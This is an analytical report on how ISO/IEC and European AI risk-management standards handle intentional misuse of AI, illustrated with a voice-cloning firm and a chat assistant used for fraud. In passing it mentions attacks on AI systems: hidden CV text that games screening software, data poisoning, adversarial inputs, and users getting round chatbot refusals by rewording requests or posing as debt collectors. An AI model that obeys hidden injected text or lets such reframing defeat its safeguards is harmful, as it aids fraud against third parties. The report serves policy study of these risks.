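# Intentional misuse in ISO/IEC and European AI risk-management standards

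## What are these standards, and what counts as intentional misuse?

AI risk-management standards set out how an organisation finds, rates and reduces the risks of the AI it builds or uses. Committees of experts write them, companies adopt them voluntarily, and the European Union relies on some of them to supply the technical detail of its AI law. Intentional misuse is the use of an AI system with intent to cause harm or break the law. It ranges from drafting scam letters with a chatbot to seeking help with a weapon. The methods in these standards come from corporate risk management and product safety, which deal mostly with business losses, faults and accidents, so it is unclear how well these methods address deliberate harm.

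### Guidance, requirements and certification

A standard is an agreed, written way of doing something, such as cutting a screw thread or assessing a risk. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, while "should" marks guidance that a reader can depart from with good reason. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, describes the "shall" clauses as mandatory. When the European committee copied the AI Act's definition of an AI system into its own drafts, it changed "may" to "can", because "may" in a standard grants a permission. Annexes are either "normative", meaning they are binding, or "informative", meaning they explain or illustrate.

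Even a requirement worded as "shall" binds only an organisation that claims to follow the standard. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, note that a company may ignore the European standards and work from its own reading of the law, but it then gives up the official approval that comes with following them.

An organisation can be certified against a standard only if the standard contains requirements. A certification body, usually a private company, checks the organisation's records and practices against each requirement and issues a certificate if they pass. ISO does not issue certificates itself. Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, which contains requirements for managing AI, but not against ISO 31000 or ISO/IEC 23894, which contain only guidance.

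Standards also differ in what they cover. A management-system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's policies, division of responsibility and regular review of its own work, while a product-safety standard covers whether the remaining risk in a particular product is acceptable. A company with orderly procedures can still release a dangerous product.

### Who writes them

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are non-governmental bodies whose members are national standards organisations. They share a committee for information technology, and its subcommittee SC 42 writes the international AI standards, including ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001. A different ISO committee wrote ISO 31000, which covers risk of every kind and contains nothing specific to AI.

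CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. Their members are the national bodies of 34 countries, including some outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21. Experts join it through their national bodies, and CEN and CENELEC do not pay them. According to a 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, JTC 21 has published 18 standards and has 35 in development.

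European committees prefer to reuse international standards, but the European Commission judged that the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the quality management system that EU law requires. It asked for a new European standard, which became EN 18286.

### The AI Act and the European drafts

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others. It has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure, and for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks.

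That separation determines what JTC 21 is working on. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems in ten areas, including risk management, cybersecurity and quality management. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the committee missed its first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025, and the Commission had still not requested any standard for general-purpose models. Partly because of this delay, EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

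A European standard passes through six steps, which Pouget and colleagues describe in detail:

1. The Commission makes a formal request.
2. A working group drafts the text.
3. National bodies comment and vote on the draft in an "enquiry".
4. They hold a formal vote on the revised text.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish it.
6. The Commission assesses it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

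Only the last step gives the standard its legal effect, which is a presumption that whoever follows it meets the corresponding parts of the law. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft that has not yet become a European standard ("EN"). Such drafts can still change a great deal. A draft that receives very negative comments can go back for rewriting, and a working group sometimes settles a dispute by deleting the disputed material, even if the standard then covers less than the Commission asked for.

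### The generic risk-management process

Nearly all the documents discussed here use some version of one process. The OECD's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894)* (2026) lists its activities as they appear in the international guidance. A company that sells voice-cloning software could work through them like this:

- **Set the context.** The company writes down what the software is for, who will use it, what it wants to achieve and how much risk it will accept.
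- **Identify.** It lists what could go wrong and how. One entry might be a caller who imitates a grandson's voice and asks his grandmother for money.
- **Analyse.** It estimates how likely that is and how bad it would be.
- **Evaluate.** It compares the estimate with the limits it set at the start and decides whether to act.
- **Treat.** It changes something: it might demand proof that the owner of a voice has consented, or drop the feature. Whatever risk is left afterwards is the residual risk.
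- **Monitor.** It follows complaints and news of fresh scams, and goes back to the earlier steps when the picture changes.

Organizations consult outsiders and keep records throughout the process. Product-safety standards use slightly different terms (for example, "risk control" instead of "treatment"), but the steps come in much the same order.

The grandmother will appear on the list only if somebody at the second step happens to think of a customer with bad intentions. What happens to her entry afterwards depends on what the company means by "risk".

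### Two definitions of risk

The international and the European texts define the word differently.

| | ISO 31000 sense | Product-safety sense |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The effect of uncertainty on objectives | The probability of an occurrence of harm, combined with the severity of that harm |
| Where it applies | ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 | The AI Act, prEN 18228, prEN 18282 |
| Point of reference | What the organisation wants to achieve | What can happen to people |
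| Can the effect be good? | Yes, an uncertain gain counts too | No |
| Name for the origin of a risk | Risk source: anything that, alone or in combination, can give rise to risk | Hazard: a potential source of harm |

In the example of the cloned grandson, the harm to the grandmother counts directly under the product-safety definition, whether or not the company ever hears of it. Under the ISO 31000 definition, it counts through its effect on the company's objectives. It may lead to a lawsuit or drive customers away, or the company may have made public safety one of its objectives. A conscientious firm can reach the same answer under either definition. But a firm with narrow objectives, and little chance of anyone tracing the fraud back to it, could rate the same misuse as trivial under ISO 31000 and serious under the product-safety definition.

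The scope clause of prEN 18228, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, deliberately excludes the management of risks that organisations themselves face. Neither definition includes a formula. "Combined" does not have to mean multiplied, and the same draft includes a note that severity need not be a number.

### Three kinds of misuse

Discussions of AI "misuse" often run together three situations that differ in who acts and who suffers.

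**A person uses a working system to harm others.** A teenager feeds a classmate's photograph into an image generator and gets a fake nude picture to pass around. Nobody has broken into the generator, and it has worked normally. This is what intentional misuse means here, and it is the main subject. EU legislators have already singled out this example in the July 2026 amendment, which from 2 December 2026 prohibits AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

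**Someone attacks the system.** A job applicant hides a line of white text in a CV so that the employer's screening software ranks it first. The software is the target of the attack, and it fails at its job. The draft cybersecurity standard, in the preview on iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, deals with such attacks, including data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the data a system learns from, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause errors.

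**A business customer deploys a system abusively.** A letting agency buys scoring software and turns tenants away because of their behaviour in unrelated parts of life. The AI Act bans some abuses of this kind. Enforcement of its prohibitions on manipulative systems and certain forms of social scoring was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Under the Act, the agency is a "deployer", meaning anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal and non-professional use. That exception excludes the teenager. The Act's duties on deployers therefore do not reach many of the people who misuse AI on purpose, which makes the provider's own precautions more important.

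These cases can overlap. A person who tricks a chatbot into dropping its safeguards, and then uses its answers to hurt someone, has attacked the system as a step towards misusing it. This is intentional misuse because the person means to harm a third party.

The AI Act's own term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", overlaps with these categories. It means use outside a high-risk system's "intended purpose" that a provider could expect, given how people behave or how other systems interact with this one. The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Letting software for sorting job applications make the final hiring decision fits the definition, even if the manager responsible means no harm. Malicious use may also fit, and JTC 21 has added a note to its draft saying that such misuse can be intentional.

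### The documents and their status

Seven documents come up repeatedly. The first three are international, the next three come from JTC 21, and the last is not a standard.

| Document | Who wrote it | What it applies to | Guidance or requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000:2018, risk management | ISO | Any organisation, any kind of risk | Guidance | Published 2018 |
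| ISO/IEC 23894:2023, AI risk management | SC 42 | Organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI | Guidance, for use alongside ISO 31000 | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023, AI management system | SC 42 | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Requirements; open to certification | Published 2023 |
| prEN 18228, AI risk management | JTC 21 | Providers of AI systems; risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Requirements, with some guidance | Draft; publication planned for March 2027 |
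| prEN 18282, AI cybersecurity | JTC 21 | High-risk AI systems | Requirements, with informative annexes | Draft; publication planned for January 2027 |
| EN 18286:2026, quality management system | JTC 21 | Providers of AI systems, to meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems | Requirements, with some guidance | Published July 2026; in the Official Journal since October 2026 |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Independent experts, in a process that the Commission organised | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Voluntary commitments | In use since 2025 |

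EN 18286 is the only one of the European standards to have completed all six steps. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to make the standards available by the end of 2026, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The two drafts most relevant to misuse, prEN 18228 and prEN 18282, are now planned for after that date.

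### What the public can read

The AI Act and the Code of Practice are free, but most of the standards are sold. The German standards body DIN (2026) charges from €173.40 for the draft of prEN 18228, and did so even during the public comment period from 11 September to 11 November 2026. A case before the European Court of Justice has raised the question of whether standards bodies may charge for texts that directly support EU law. When Pouget and colleagues updated their account in July 2025, they could not yet tell how the case would affect the fees.

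Texts at an earlier stage are even harder to see. Experts on the committee may not reveal the contents of working drafts, and the European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which is meant to bring more people into the work, reminds readers that every ongoing project is confidential. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, took up the matter in November 2026 and asked the Commission to ensure more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

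Free previews fill part of the gap. The preview of prEN 18228, a 71-page document, contains the introduction, the scope, the full table of contents and most of the definitions, ending at the definition of acceptable risk. Clauses 4 to 12, which contain the requirements, appear only as headings. The preview of prEN 18282 also ends among the definitions. This report uses public material, so it can quote the scope and key terms of these drafts exactly, but for the later clauses it has to rely on headings and outside commentary. The sections below note which kind of evidence supports each claim. For example, the heading of Clause 6.2.2 of prEN 18228, "Reasonably foreseeable misuse", shows that the committee gave misuse its own step, but the public text does not show what a provider has to do in that step or whether the provider has to consider people who plan to hurt others.

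## How do ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 identify risks, and where does a deliberate attacker appear?

Neither ISO 31000 nor ISO/IEC 23894, the two international guidance documents on risk, mentions a person who uses a working AI system to commit a crime. An organisation could record such a person under ISO 31000's general prompt, "threats and opportunities". ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts ISO 31000 to AI, lists several attacks on AI systems and one case in which a system is used in a way its designers never planned. An organisation following either document can record intentional misuse or leave it out without departing from the text.

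ISO 31000's process clauses are available in English, but the free English previews of ISO/IEC 23894 stop at clause 6.3.3, just before risk assessment begins. AZSTAND, the Azerbaijani standards institute, has made its adoption of ISO/IEC 23894, *İnformasiya texnologiyaları* (2024), public in full and declares it identical to the international edition. This account follows the Azerbaijani text for clauses 6.3.3 to 6.7 and the annexes, so its wording may differ slightly from the English edition.

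### The eleven factors in ISO 31000

Clause 6.4.2 of ISO 31000 covers risk identification, whose purpose is to find, recognise and describe risks that might "help or prevent an organization achieving its objectives" (ISO, 2018). The organisation chooses its own techniques but should consider eleven factors and the relationships between them. The clause lists these factors without explaining them. The table below applies them to the voice-cloning company from the previous section; the entries on the right are illustrations and do not come from ISO.

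| Factor in clause 6.4.2 | What the voice-cloning company might enter |
|---|---|
| Sources of risk, tangible and intangible | Customers who want to imitate somebody else; a weak consent policy |
| Causes and events | A caller clones a grandson's voice and asks for money |
| Threats and opportunities | Organised phone fraud; a growing market for audiobooks |
| Vulnerabilities and capabilities | Anyone can upload a recording; staff can trace a clip to an account |
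| Changes in the external and internal context | A new law on imitating voices; a move to free accounts |
| Signs of emerging risks | More enquiries from banks about suspicious calls |
| Nature and value of assets and resources | The voice model; the company's good name |
| Consequences and their impact on objectives | A lawsuit; lost customers |
| Limits of knowledge and reliability of information | Victims rarely know which software the caller used |
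| Time-related factors | A fraud takes minutes, an investigation takes weeks |
| Biases, assumptions and beliefs of those involved | The founders' belief that their customers are honest |

A company can fill every row whether or not it has thought of a fraudster. If it has not, its source of risk might be an ageing server, its threat a cheaper competitor and its vulnerability a dependence on one cloud supplier.

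The closest the clause comes to mentioning an attacker is the word "threats", which ISO's *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018) does not define. The document defines eight terms, including risk, risk source, event and consequence, but not harm or misuse. A note to the definition of risk pairs threats with opportunities, as the negative and positive sides of a departure from what the organisation expected. In this sense, a drought and a criminal can both be threats.

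Some of the wording does support including misuse. Organisations should identify risks "whether or not their sources are under its control", so a provider cannot exclude fraud by arguing that customers make their own choices. ISO also advises organisations to consider the variability of human behaviour throughout the process. A "stakeholder" is anyone who can affect an activity or be affected by it, which includes both the fraudster and the grandmother. But the process treats stakeholders mainly as people to inform and consult. The grandmother's views could change how the company rates the risk, but the company is unlikely to consult the fraudster.

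### What ISO/IEC 23894 adds

In ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), SC 42 kept the clause numbers of ISO 31000 and added AI-specific advice where it thought this necessary. In many places the document states only that the ISO 31000 guidance applies, but for risk identification it adds five sub-clauses, 6.4.2.2 to 6.4.2.6.

The organisation first identifies assets and their value, grouped by whom they matter to. Examples for the organisation itself are data, models, AI systems, reputation and trust. For individuals, they are personal data, privacy, health and safety. For communities and societies, they include the environment, access to education and equity. The organisation therefore counts the health of people outside it as an asset even before working out whether harm to them would affect the organisation.

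Risk sources come next, and this is where one would expect to find a malicious user. AZSTAND lists ten areas in which to look:

- the organisation
- processes and procedures
- management routines
- personnel
- the physical environment
- data
- the configuration of the AI system
- the environment in which it runs
- hardware, software, networks and services
- dependence on external parties

The list is open-ended but does not mention users. "Personnel" would cover a dishonest employee, and on a generous reading users could count as part of the environment in which the system runs. Most of the other areas suggest faults or poor configuration.

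Another model available to SC 42 was the 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27005 (*Information technology — Security techniques — Information security risk management*, since replaced), which divides risk identification into assets, threats, existing controls, vulnerabilities and consequences. ISO/IEC 23894 uses the sequence assets, risk sources, events and outcomes, controls, and consequences. The similarity suggests a common ancestry, but ISO/IEC 23894 has no separate step for threats or for vulnerabilities. Security specialists commonly use "threat" for a person with a motive as well as for accidents, so a team identifying threats has much more reason to ask who might want to cause harm than a team looking for "risk sources" in the ten areas above.

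At the third step, the organisation identifies events and their outcomes. SC 42 suggests twelve sources for these, including scientific papers, market data, reports of incidents with similar systems, field trials, usability studies, expert interviews and simulations. Incident reports are probably the easiest way for an organisation to notice intentional misuse. For example, a provider of voice-cloning software that reads about other companies' products will soon come across fraud. The list does not mention red-teaming, in which testers act as an attacker or a malicious user and try to get harmful results out of a system. A provider could count red-teaming as a trial or a simulation, but would have to think of it itself.

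The organisation then records its existing controls and considers how well they work and, in particular, how they fail. SC 42 gives no example of this, but for a chatbot, one control might be training the model to refuse certain requests, and it might fail when someone rewords a request.

Consequences are the last and most detailed of the five. The organisation should identify consequences for itself and for individuals, communities, groups and societies, and look for differences between the people who benefit from a technology and those it harms. The consequences for organisations include repair time, lost opportunities, threats to people's health or safety, damaged reputation, fines and disputes with customers. For individuals and society, SC 42 lets an organisation consider how critical an effect on, say, privacy or human rights would be, without working out the effect on each person separately.

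Two remarks in the table of principles in ISO/IEC 23894 also bear on misuse. Organisations should set up ways to identify issues with emerging "risks, trends, technologies, uses and actors", which is broad enough to include a criminal group that has just discovered a new tool. ISO/IEC 23894 also advises developers to keep track of further uses of their systems, but adds that intellectual property, contracts or market conditions can limit how far they can do so. Neither remark mentions bad intentions, and a provider could cite the limits in the second to explain why it knows little about what its customers do.

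### The three annexes

Annex A describes eleven objectives for an organisation to consider when it identifies risks, from accountability and fairness to safety and security. Annex B describes seven groups of risk sources. Annex C matches the risk process to the stages of an AI system's life. All three are informative. The passages most relevant to attackers and misuse are these:

| Place | Subject | Relevant content |
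|---|---|---|
| A.8 | Privacy | Harm from the misuse or disclosure of personal data; protection against queries that extract information about a person |
| A.9 | Robustness | Performance under invalid inputs or stressful conditions, whatever their cause |
| A.10 | Safety | Danger to life, health, property or the environment; the examples are vehicles, manufacturing plant and robots |
| A.11 | Security | Data poisoning, adversarial attacks and model theft |
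| B.3 | Lack of transparency | A warning that too much openness can create security risks |
| B.5 | Machine learning | Insecure data collection, which can allow data poisoning, adversarial attacks or other manipulation |
| B.7 | Life cycle | Use in contexts that the design process did not foresee; reuse for a new purpose |
| Annex C | Risk management at each stage | Nothing on attackers or misuse |

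Every attack named in A.11 and B.5 is an attack on the system. A fraudster who asks a chatbot for a persuasive letter is not attacking the system, and the harm falls on whoever receives the letter. The privacy clause covers harm to outsiders, but only harm done through their data.

The passage on reuse in B.7 comes closest to misuse in the ordinary sense. AZSTAND gives the example of a system designed to recognise faces in social network photographs being used to look for crime suspects in surveillance footage. According to SC 42, the danger is that the second use demands far more accuracy than the first. Greater accuracy would solve this quality problem, but it usually makes matters worse when someone intends harm.

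Elsewhere, the annexes describe a careful, cooperative user. Under AI expertise (A.3), end users should understand the system well enough to detect and override its wrong decisions. This is sensible advice for a hospital or a bank, but it doesn't help when the user wants the harmful output.

The annexes of ISO/IEC 23894 matter more than their informative status suggests. According to clause 6.4.1, experience shows that the catalogue in Annex B, though not exhaustive, is a useful baseline for an organisation's first assessment. A team new to the subject will thus start from seven groups of risk sources, none of which includes a user with bad intentions. Annex C pairs every stage, from inception through deployment and operation to retirement, with a new or adjusted assessment, so a provider that missed a form of misuse at the design stage can add it later.

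### Harm to strangers and the organisation's objectives

The definition of risk creates a second difficulty, which would remain even if every list included users. As the previous section explained, harm to a stranger counts under ISO 31000 only if it affects the organisation's own objectives. Consistent with this, the standard defines a "consequence" as the outcome of an event "affecting objectives", and ISO describes the scope as risk "faced by organizations".

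Suppose a company's chat assistant helps fraudsters write letters from an invented debt collector, and the letters cost pensioners €1 million a year. The company estimates a 2 per cent chance that someone will trace the letters to its assistant, and expects the resulting scandal to cost it €500,000. Its own expected loss is therefore 0.02 × €500,000 = €10,000. A filter that costs €50,000 a year and prevents half the fraud would save the pensioners €500,000 but save the company at most €10,000. If money is the company's only objective, it will rate the risk as small and not buy the filter. ISO does not prescribe this calculation, but its definition of risk allows it.

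The result changes if the company has other objectives. If it wants to be known as trustworthy, the harm counts for more, but only as far as people connect the company with the letters. If it aims to stay within the law, the harm counts for more where the company has a legal duty concerning what its customers do. If its stated objectives include a duty to society, the whole €1 million counts, whether or not anybody finds out, but its managers choose whether to adopt that duty.

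The treatments listed in ISO 31000 show the same dependence on the company's objectives. One treatment is to share a risk, for example by buying insurance. A policy that pays the company's legal costs reduces the effect on its objectives but not the harm to the pensioners. Another treatment is to take or increase a risk in pursuit of an opportunity. When a feature attracts both honest customers and fraudsters, the gain and the loss can fall on different people, and the definition of risk does not distinguish who gains from who loses.

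Defenders of the process can reply that this reading is ungenerous, and a good deal of the text supports them. ISO 31000 says that risk criteria should take account of the organisation's obligations and stakeholders' views, and that the justification for a treatment should be "broader than solely economic considerations". ISO/IEC 23894 goes further. It names consequences for individuals and societies, lists safety among the objectives to consider, and in clause 6.4.3.2 separates the analysis of effects on the business from that of effects on individuals and on society. ISO/IEC 42001 has its own rules on assessing such impacts. A company that entered €10,000 and stopped there would have ignored much of this advice.

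The reply is right that a company that follows ISO/IEC 23894 should record the pensioners' loss as well as its own, but the company still decides how much weight to give that loss. The standard leaves the governing body to set the organisation's objectives and its appetite for risk. It also takes its definitions from ISO 31000, so a "consequence" is still an outcome that affects objectives. In a note in clause 4, SC 42 warns that some other standards use "risk" only for negative outcomes, and that the difference often confuses people who try to apply the standards. The note does not settle which meaning should prevail when someone outside the organisation bears the harm.

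According to another note, in clause 6.4.2.6, consequences for individuals and society tend to become consequences for the organisation. For example, a safety incident involving a product's user can lead to liability claims, a worse reputation and lower sales. This is plausible for a faulty product, since the injured person owns it and knows who made it. It is less plausible for a fraudulent letter written by a chatbot, because the recipient does not know which chatbot wrote it, or that a chatbot was involved.

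### A chat assistant, clause by clause

The same company can now follow ISO/IEC 23894 in order. It runs a general-purpose chat assistant for the public, and one of its users wants those letters.

1. **Scope and context (6.3.2 and 6.3.3).** The company records that the assistant answers questions and drafts text. It goes through a list of stakeholders that includes customers, end users, regulators and local communities, and considers whether the system could harm people. Someone may already think of fraud here, but the end users are on the list as people with interests to respect.
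2. **Criteria (6.3.4).** It decides how to measure risk and how much to accept, taking into account the possible effect on the objectives in Annex A. If its idea of safety comes from the examples there, it will be thinking of machinery.
3. **Assets (6.4.2.2).** It lists its model, its brand and its users' stored conversations. The pensioners' savings could go under things of value to individuals, although SC 42's examples do not include money.
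4. **Risk sources (6.4.2.3).** This is the natural place to write "a user who wants help with a crime". The company has to supply the entry itself, since none of the ten areas prompts it directly.
5. **Events and outcomes (6.4.2.4).** The matching event is "the assistant drafts a false demand for payment". If the company overlooked the user at the previous step, incident reports from rival assistants may bring the fraud in here.
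6. **Controls and consequences (6.4.2.5 and 6.4.2.6).** It notes that the assistant refuses openly fraudulent requests, and that users sometimes get round the refusal by claiming to run a real collection agency. It enters the pensioners' losses beside its own possible fines.
7. **Likelihood (6.4.3.3).** The estimate can draw on the frequency and severity of threats, the number of risk sources and how well the controls work. It can also draw on the motivation of "internal actors", meaning people inside the organisation. SC 42 does not mention the motivation of anyone outside it. The company should estimate a likelihood only where this is useful, and the clause warns of the difficulties when the margin of error is large.
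8. **Treatment and records (6.5 and 6.7).** It might improve the refusals, limit how many letters one account can produce, or accept the risk. The minimum record includes the method, the people who made the assessment and a description of the intended use. It has no entry for uses that the company does not intend. After release, the company should collect information about its own product and similar ones on the market and check for risks it had missed, which gives the fraudster another chance to appear.

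The team could write a long register, with entries under every heading, without ever thinking of the fraudster. Under the ten areas in step 4, it might enter risks such as staff turnover, unrepresentative training data, a wrong software setting, overloaded servers and dependence on a cloud host. Under events, it might enter outages, biased answers and leaked conversations. A reviewer who compared the register with the guidance would find no gap, because no clause names the missing entry, and even a clause that did would only be a recommendation.

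A provider is unlikely to leave out a crime as common as fraud, because any competent search for incidents would find it, and a provider that ignored the results would be following the guidance badly. Rare and grave misuse is harder to identify. If nobody has yet used a chatbot successfully for a particular kind of attack, there are no incident reports or market data to find, so whether the risk is listed depends on which experts the provider interviews and what it asks them. Even if the risk is listed, a single estimate of likelihood may poorly describe a person who changes plans after the chatbot refuses a request.

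### Status and revision

ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 only give guidance, so leaving out misuse would not put a company's certification at risk, because neither document can be used for certification. ISO suggests using ISO 31000 as a benchmark in internal or external audits, and a company that left out misuse could still do so.

According to CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), CEN approved ISO/IEC 23894 without modification on 12 February 2024, as EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024, and JTC 21 is the committee responsible for it. National members had until August 2024 to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standard. These duties apply to the standards bodies, not to companies, and adoption alone gives the text no legal effect under the AI Act.

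ISO is revising ISO 31000. It reviewed and confirmed the 2018 edition in 2023, but now lists it as due for revision and has circulated a committee draft of a third edition. The comment period on that draft closed on 1 March 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ISO's *Risk management — Guidelines*. The public summary still describes the 2018 text, so it doesn't show whether the new edition will deal with deliberate harm. In May 2026, the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC 23894 listed the 2023 edition as published and showed no revision.

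ISO/IEC 23894 cites the 2018 edition of ISO 31000, and under its references clause, only the cited edition applies. If the third edition of ISO 31000 included a passage on people who intend harm, SC 42 would have to revise ISO/IEC 23894 before that passage became part of the AI guidance.

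## What does ISO/IEC 42001 certification show about misuse?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an outside auditor found that a company follows an orderly process for managing its AI. As part of that process, clause 6.1.4 requires the company to assess how "foreseeable misuse" of its systems could affect people. The standard does not test whether a model helps criminals. It also sets no minimum depth for the misuse assessment, so a company that studies misuse closely and one that gives it a single line could hold the same certificate.

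Anyone can read the full English text of ISO/IEC 42001 for free in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), which the bureau declares identical to the international edition.

### What the auditor certifies

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so the auditor examines the organisation and does not pass or fail individual models. Under clause 4.3, the company sets the boundaries of its management system, so it can include one product in the certification and leave another out.

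Auditors look at a sample of records and practices, which limits what they can vouch for. EY CertifyPoint (2023) certified Google's energy management under another management-system standard, and it warns on the certificate that, because of the limits of sampling, the document does not express "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization". A company with certified energy management can still use a great deal of energy, and the same limit applies to certified AI management.

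### Where misuse enters the assessment

ISO/IEC 42001 requires two assessments. The first, in clause 6.1.2, is a risk assessment much like the generic process. The company identifies risks that help or hinder its AI objectives, assesses the consequences for itself, individuals and societies, estimates a "realistic likelihood" where applicable, and compares the result with its own criteria. When it looks for risks, it must consider the system's field of application, its intended use and the wider context, but this list does not mention misuse.

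ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk more loosely than ISO 31000 does, as the "effect of uncertainty", without the words "on objectives". A note allows, but does not require, a company to use the product-safety definition instead.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers misuse in the second assessment, the AI system impact assessment in clause 6.1.4. The company "shall" determine the potential consequences of a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse for individuals, groups and societies. It must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment. This goes further than ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, which a provider can follow without considering misuse. An impact assessment that omits misuse fails a requirement of ISO/IEC 42001, and an auditor can record that failure as a "nonconformity".

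The clause requires the company to determine and consider the consequences, but not to reduce them, so whether anything changes depends on how much risk the company has decided to accept. The clause also does not define "foreseeable misuse", so it is unclear whether the phrase includes people who mean to do harm.

The clearest reference to intentional misuse in ISO/IEC 42001 carries little weight in an audit. According to B.5.5, part of the guidance in Annex B, an organisation "should analyse how actors can misuse AI systems", and the same paragraph mentions deepfakes and attempts to influence elections. However, SC 42 worded this as a recommendation and placed it under the heading "Other information", and a company does not have to explain why it left out any of the Annex B guidance.

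### What ISO/IEC 42005 adds

In May 2025, SC 42 published a companion standard on impact assessments, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42005. It contains only guidance, so a company cannot fail an audit for ignoring it. It includes misuse in the written assessment, with clause 6.3.5 on unintended uses and clause 6.8.3 on "AI system failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse". The public can read only the headings of these clauses. Clause 6.8.3 starts and ends on the same page, so its advice on failures and misuse together fills less than a page.

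ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), a final draft that is public up to clause 5.6, defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which ISO/IEC 42001 does not. The term means use that the developer or provider did not intend, but which can result from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". SC 42 took this definition almost word for word from a general ISO/IEC guide on product safety. According to a note, users of all types count, including elderly people, children and people with disabilities. These are people who might use a product wrongly by accident.

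Whether the draft's definition of misuse covers a criminal's actions depends on whether the criminal is an "intended user", meaning a member of a group for which the system is designed. A public chat assistant is designed for almost everyone, and it is easy to predict that a few users will try fraud, so the definition covers fraud. But someone who uses a stolen password to get into a tool for licensed laboratories is not an intended user, and the provider could leave that person out of the misuse assessment while keeping to the definition. Misuse must also be "readily predictable", which fits common crimes better than rare and extreme ones.

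Other terms in the draft are broader. An "unintended use" is any use a system is not designed for, whoever the user is. A "sensitive use" is one that can have a significant adverse impact on people, and a "restricted use" is one that laws, contracts or the organisation's own policies constrain. A provider whose terms prohibit fraud could list fraud under all three. The draft also includes a sample form with a separate heading for the impact of misuse, so a company that uses the form has to write at least something about it.

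The draft also lets a company limit full assessments to systems it considers "high-risk", provided it documents what it means by the term. The company may use a shorter form to identify these systems. If that form covered only intended use, a chat assistant could be classified as low-risk before anyone considered misuse.

### The controls in Annex A

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls (measures for managing risk), none of which contains the word "misuse". Several could still help a company deal with misuse, although the guidance on them usually assumes a well-meaning user.

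Four controls (A.5.2 to A.5.5) call for an impact assessment process, records of the assessments, and an assessment of the effects on individuals and society. A provider could cover fraud, harassment and help with weapons in these assessments. B.5.3 suggests documenting foreseeable misuse, among other items.

Under control A.9.4, the organisation "shall ensure that the AI system is used according to the intended uses". This control belongs to a group about the organisation's own use of AI, and its guidance is about following the supplier's instructions, so it does not seem to oblige a provider to stop its customers from committing crimes. It suits a hospital that has bought diagnostic software better than a company that sells a chatbot to millions of people.

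The operation controls are more relevant to a provider. Under A.6.2.6, an organisation must define how it will monitor, repair, update and support a running system. Under the guidance, if people use a system for purposes it was not designed for, the organisation should consider whether those uses are appropriate. Control A.6.2.8 requires event logs at least while the system is in use, and an investigator could use them to trace a fraudulent letter to an account. SC 42 describes the logs mainly as a check that the system works as intended. The only threats it names under operation are attacks on the system: data poisoning, model theft, and inversion attacks, which reconstruct training data from a model's answers.

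Two controls deal with reports and incidents. A.8.3 requires the company to give outsiders a way to report harm. A pensioner who received a fake demand for payment could use it, but only if she knew which company to complain to. A.8.4 requires the company to have a plan for telling the system's users about incidents. In a fraud case, the user is the fraudster, and it is the victim who needs the warning. The guidance also mentions other interested parties and legal duties to notify authorities, but its main example is a data breach.

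The guidance on customers in B.10.4 has the same weakness. It suggests that a provider can treat a risk by giving the customer appropriate information so that the customer can deal with it, which doesn't work when the customer is the source of the risk.

### How a company can leave a control out

A company does not have to adopt all 38 controls. Clause 6.1.3 requires it to choose how to treat each risk, determine the controls it needs, and compare them with Annex A to check that it has not missed a necessary one. It then writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the necessary controls and justifies what it has included and excluded. It may exclude a control, for example, because the risk assessment did not find it necessary.

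The reasoning can become circular. If a provider's risk assessment rates misuse as minor, the provider can cite that rating to justify omitting a control on outside reports. Without those reports, it is less likely to learn that the rating was wrong.

The larger gap is that Annex A does not mention the usual defences against misuse: training a model to refuse certain requests, checking who opens an account and looking for patterns of abuse. A company must add its own controls where its treatment plan needs them. But if it has accepted the risk, it needs no extra controls and does not have to explain why it has no fraud filter.

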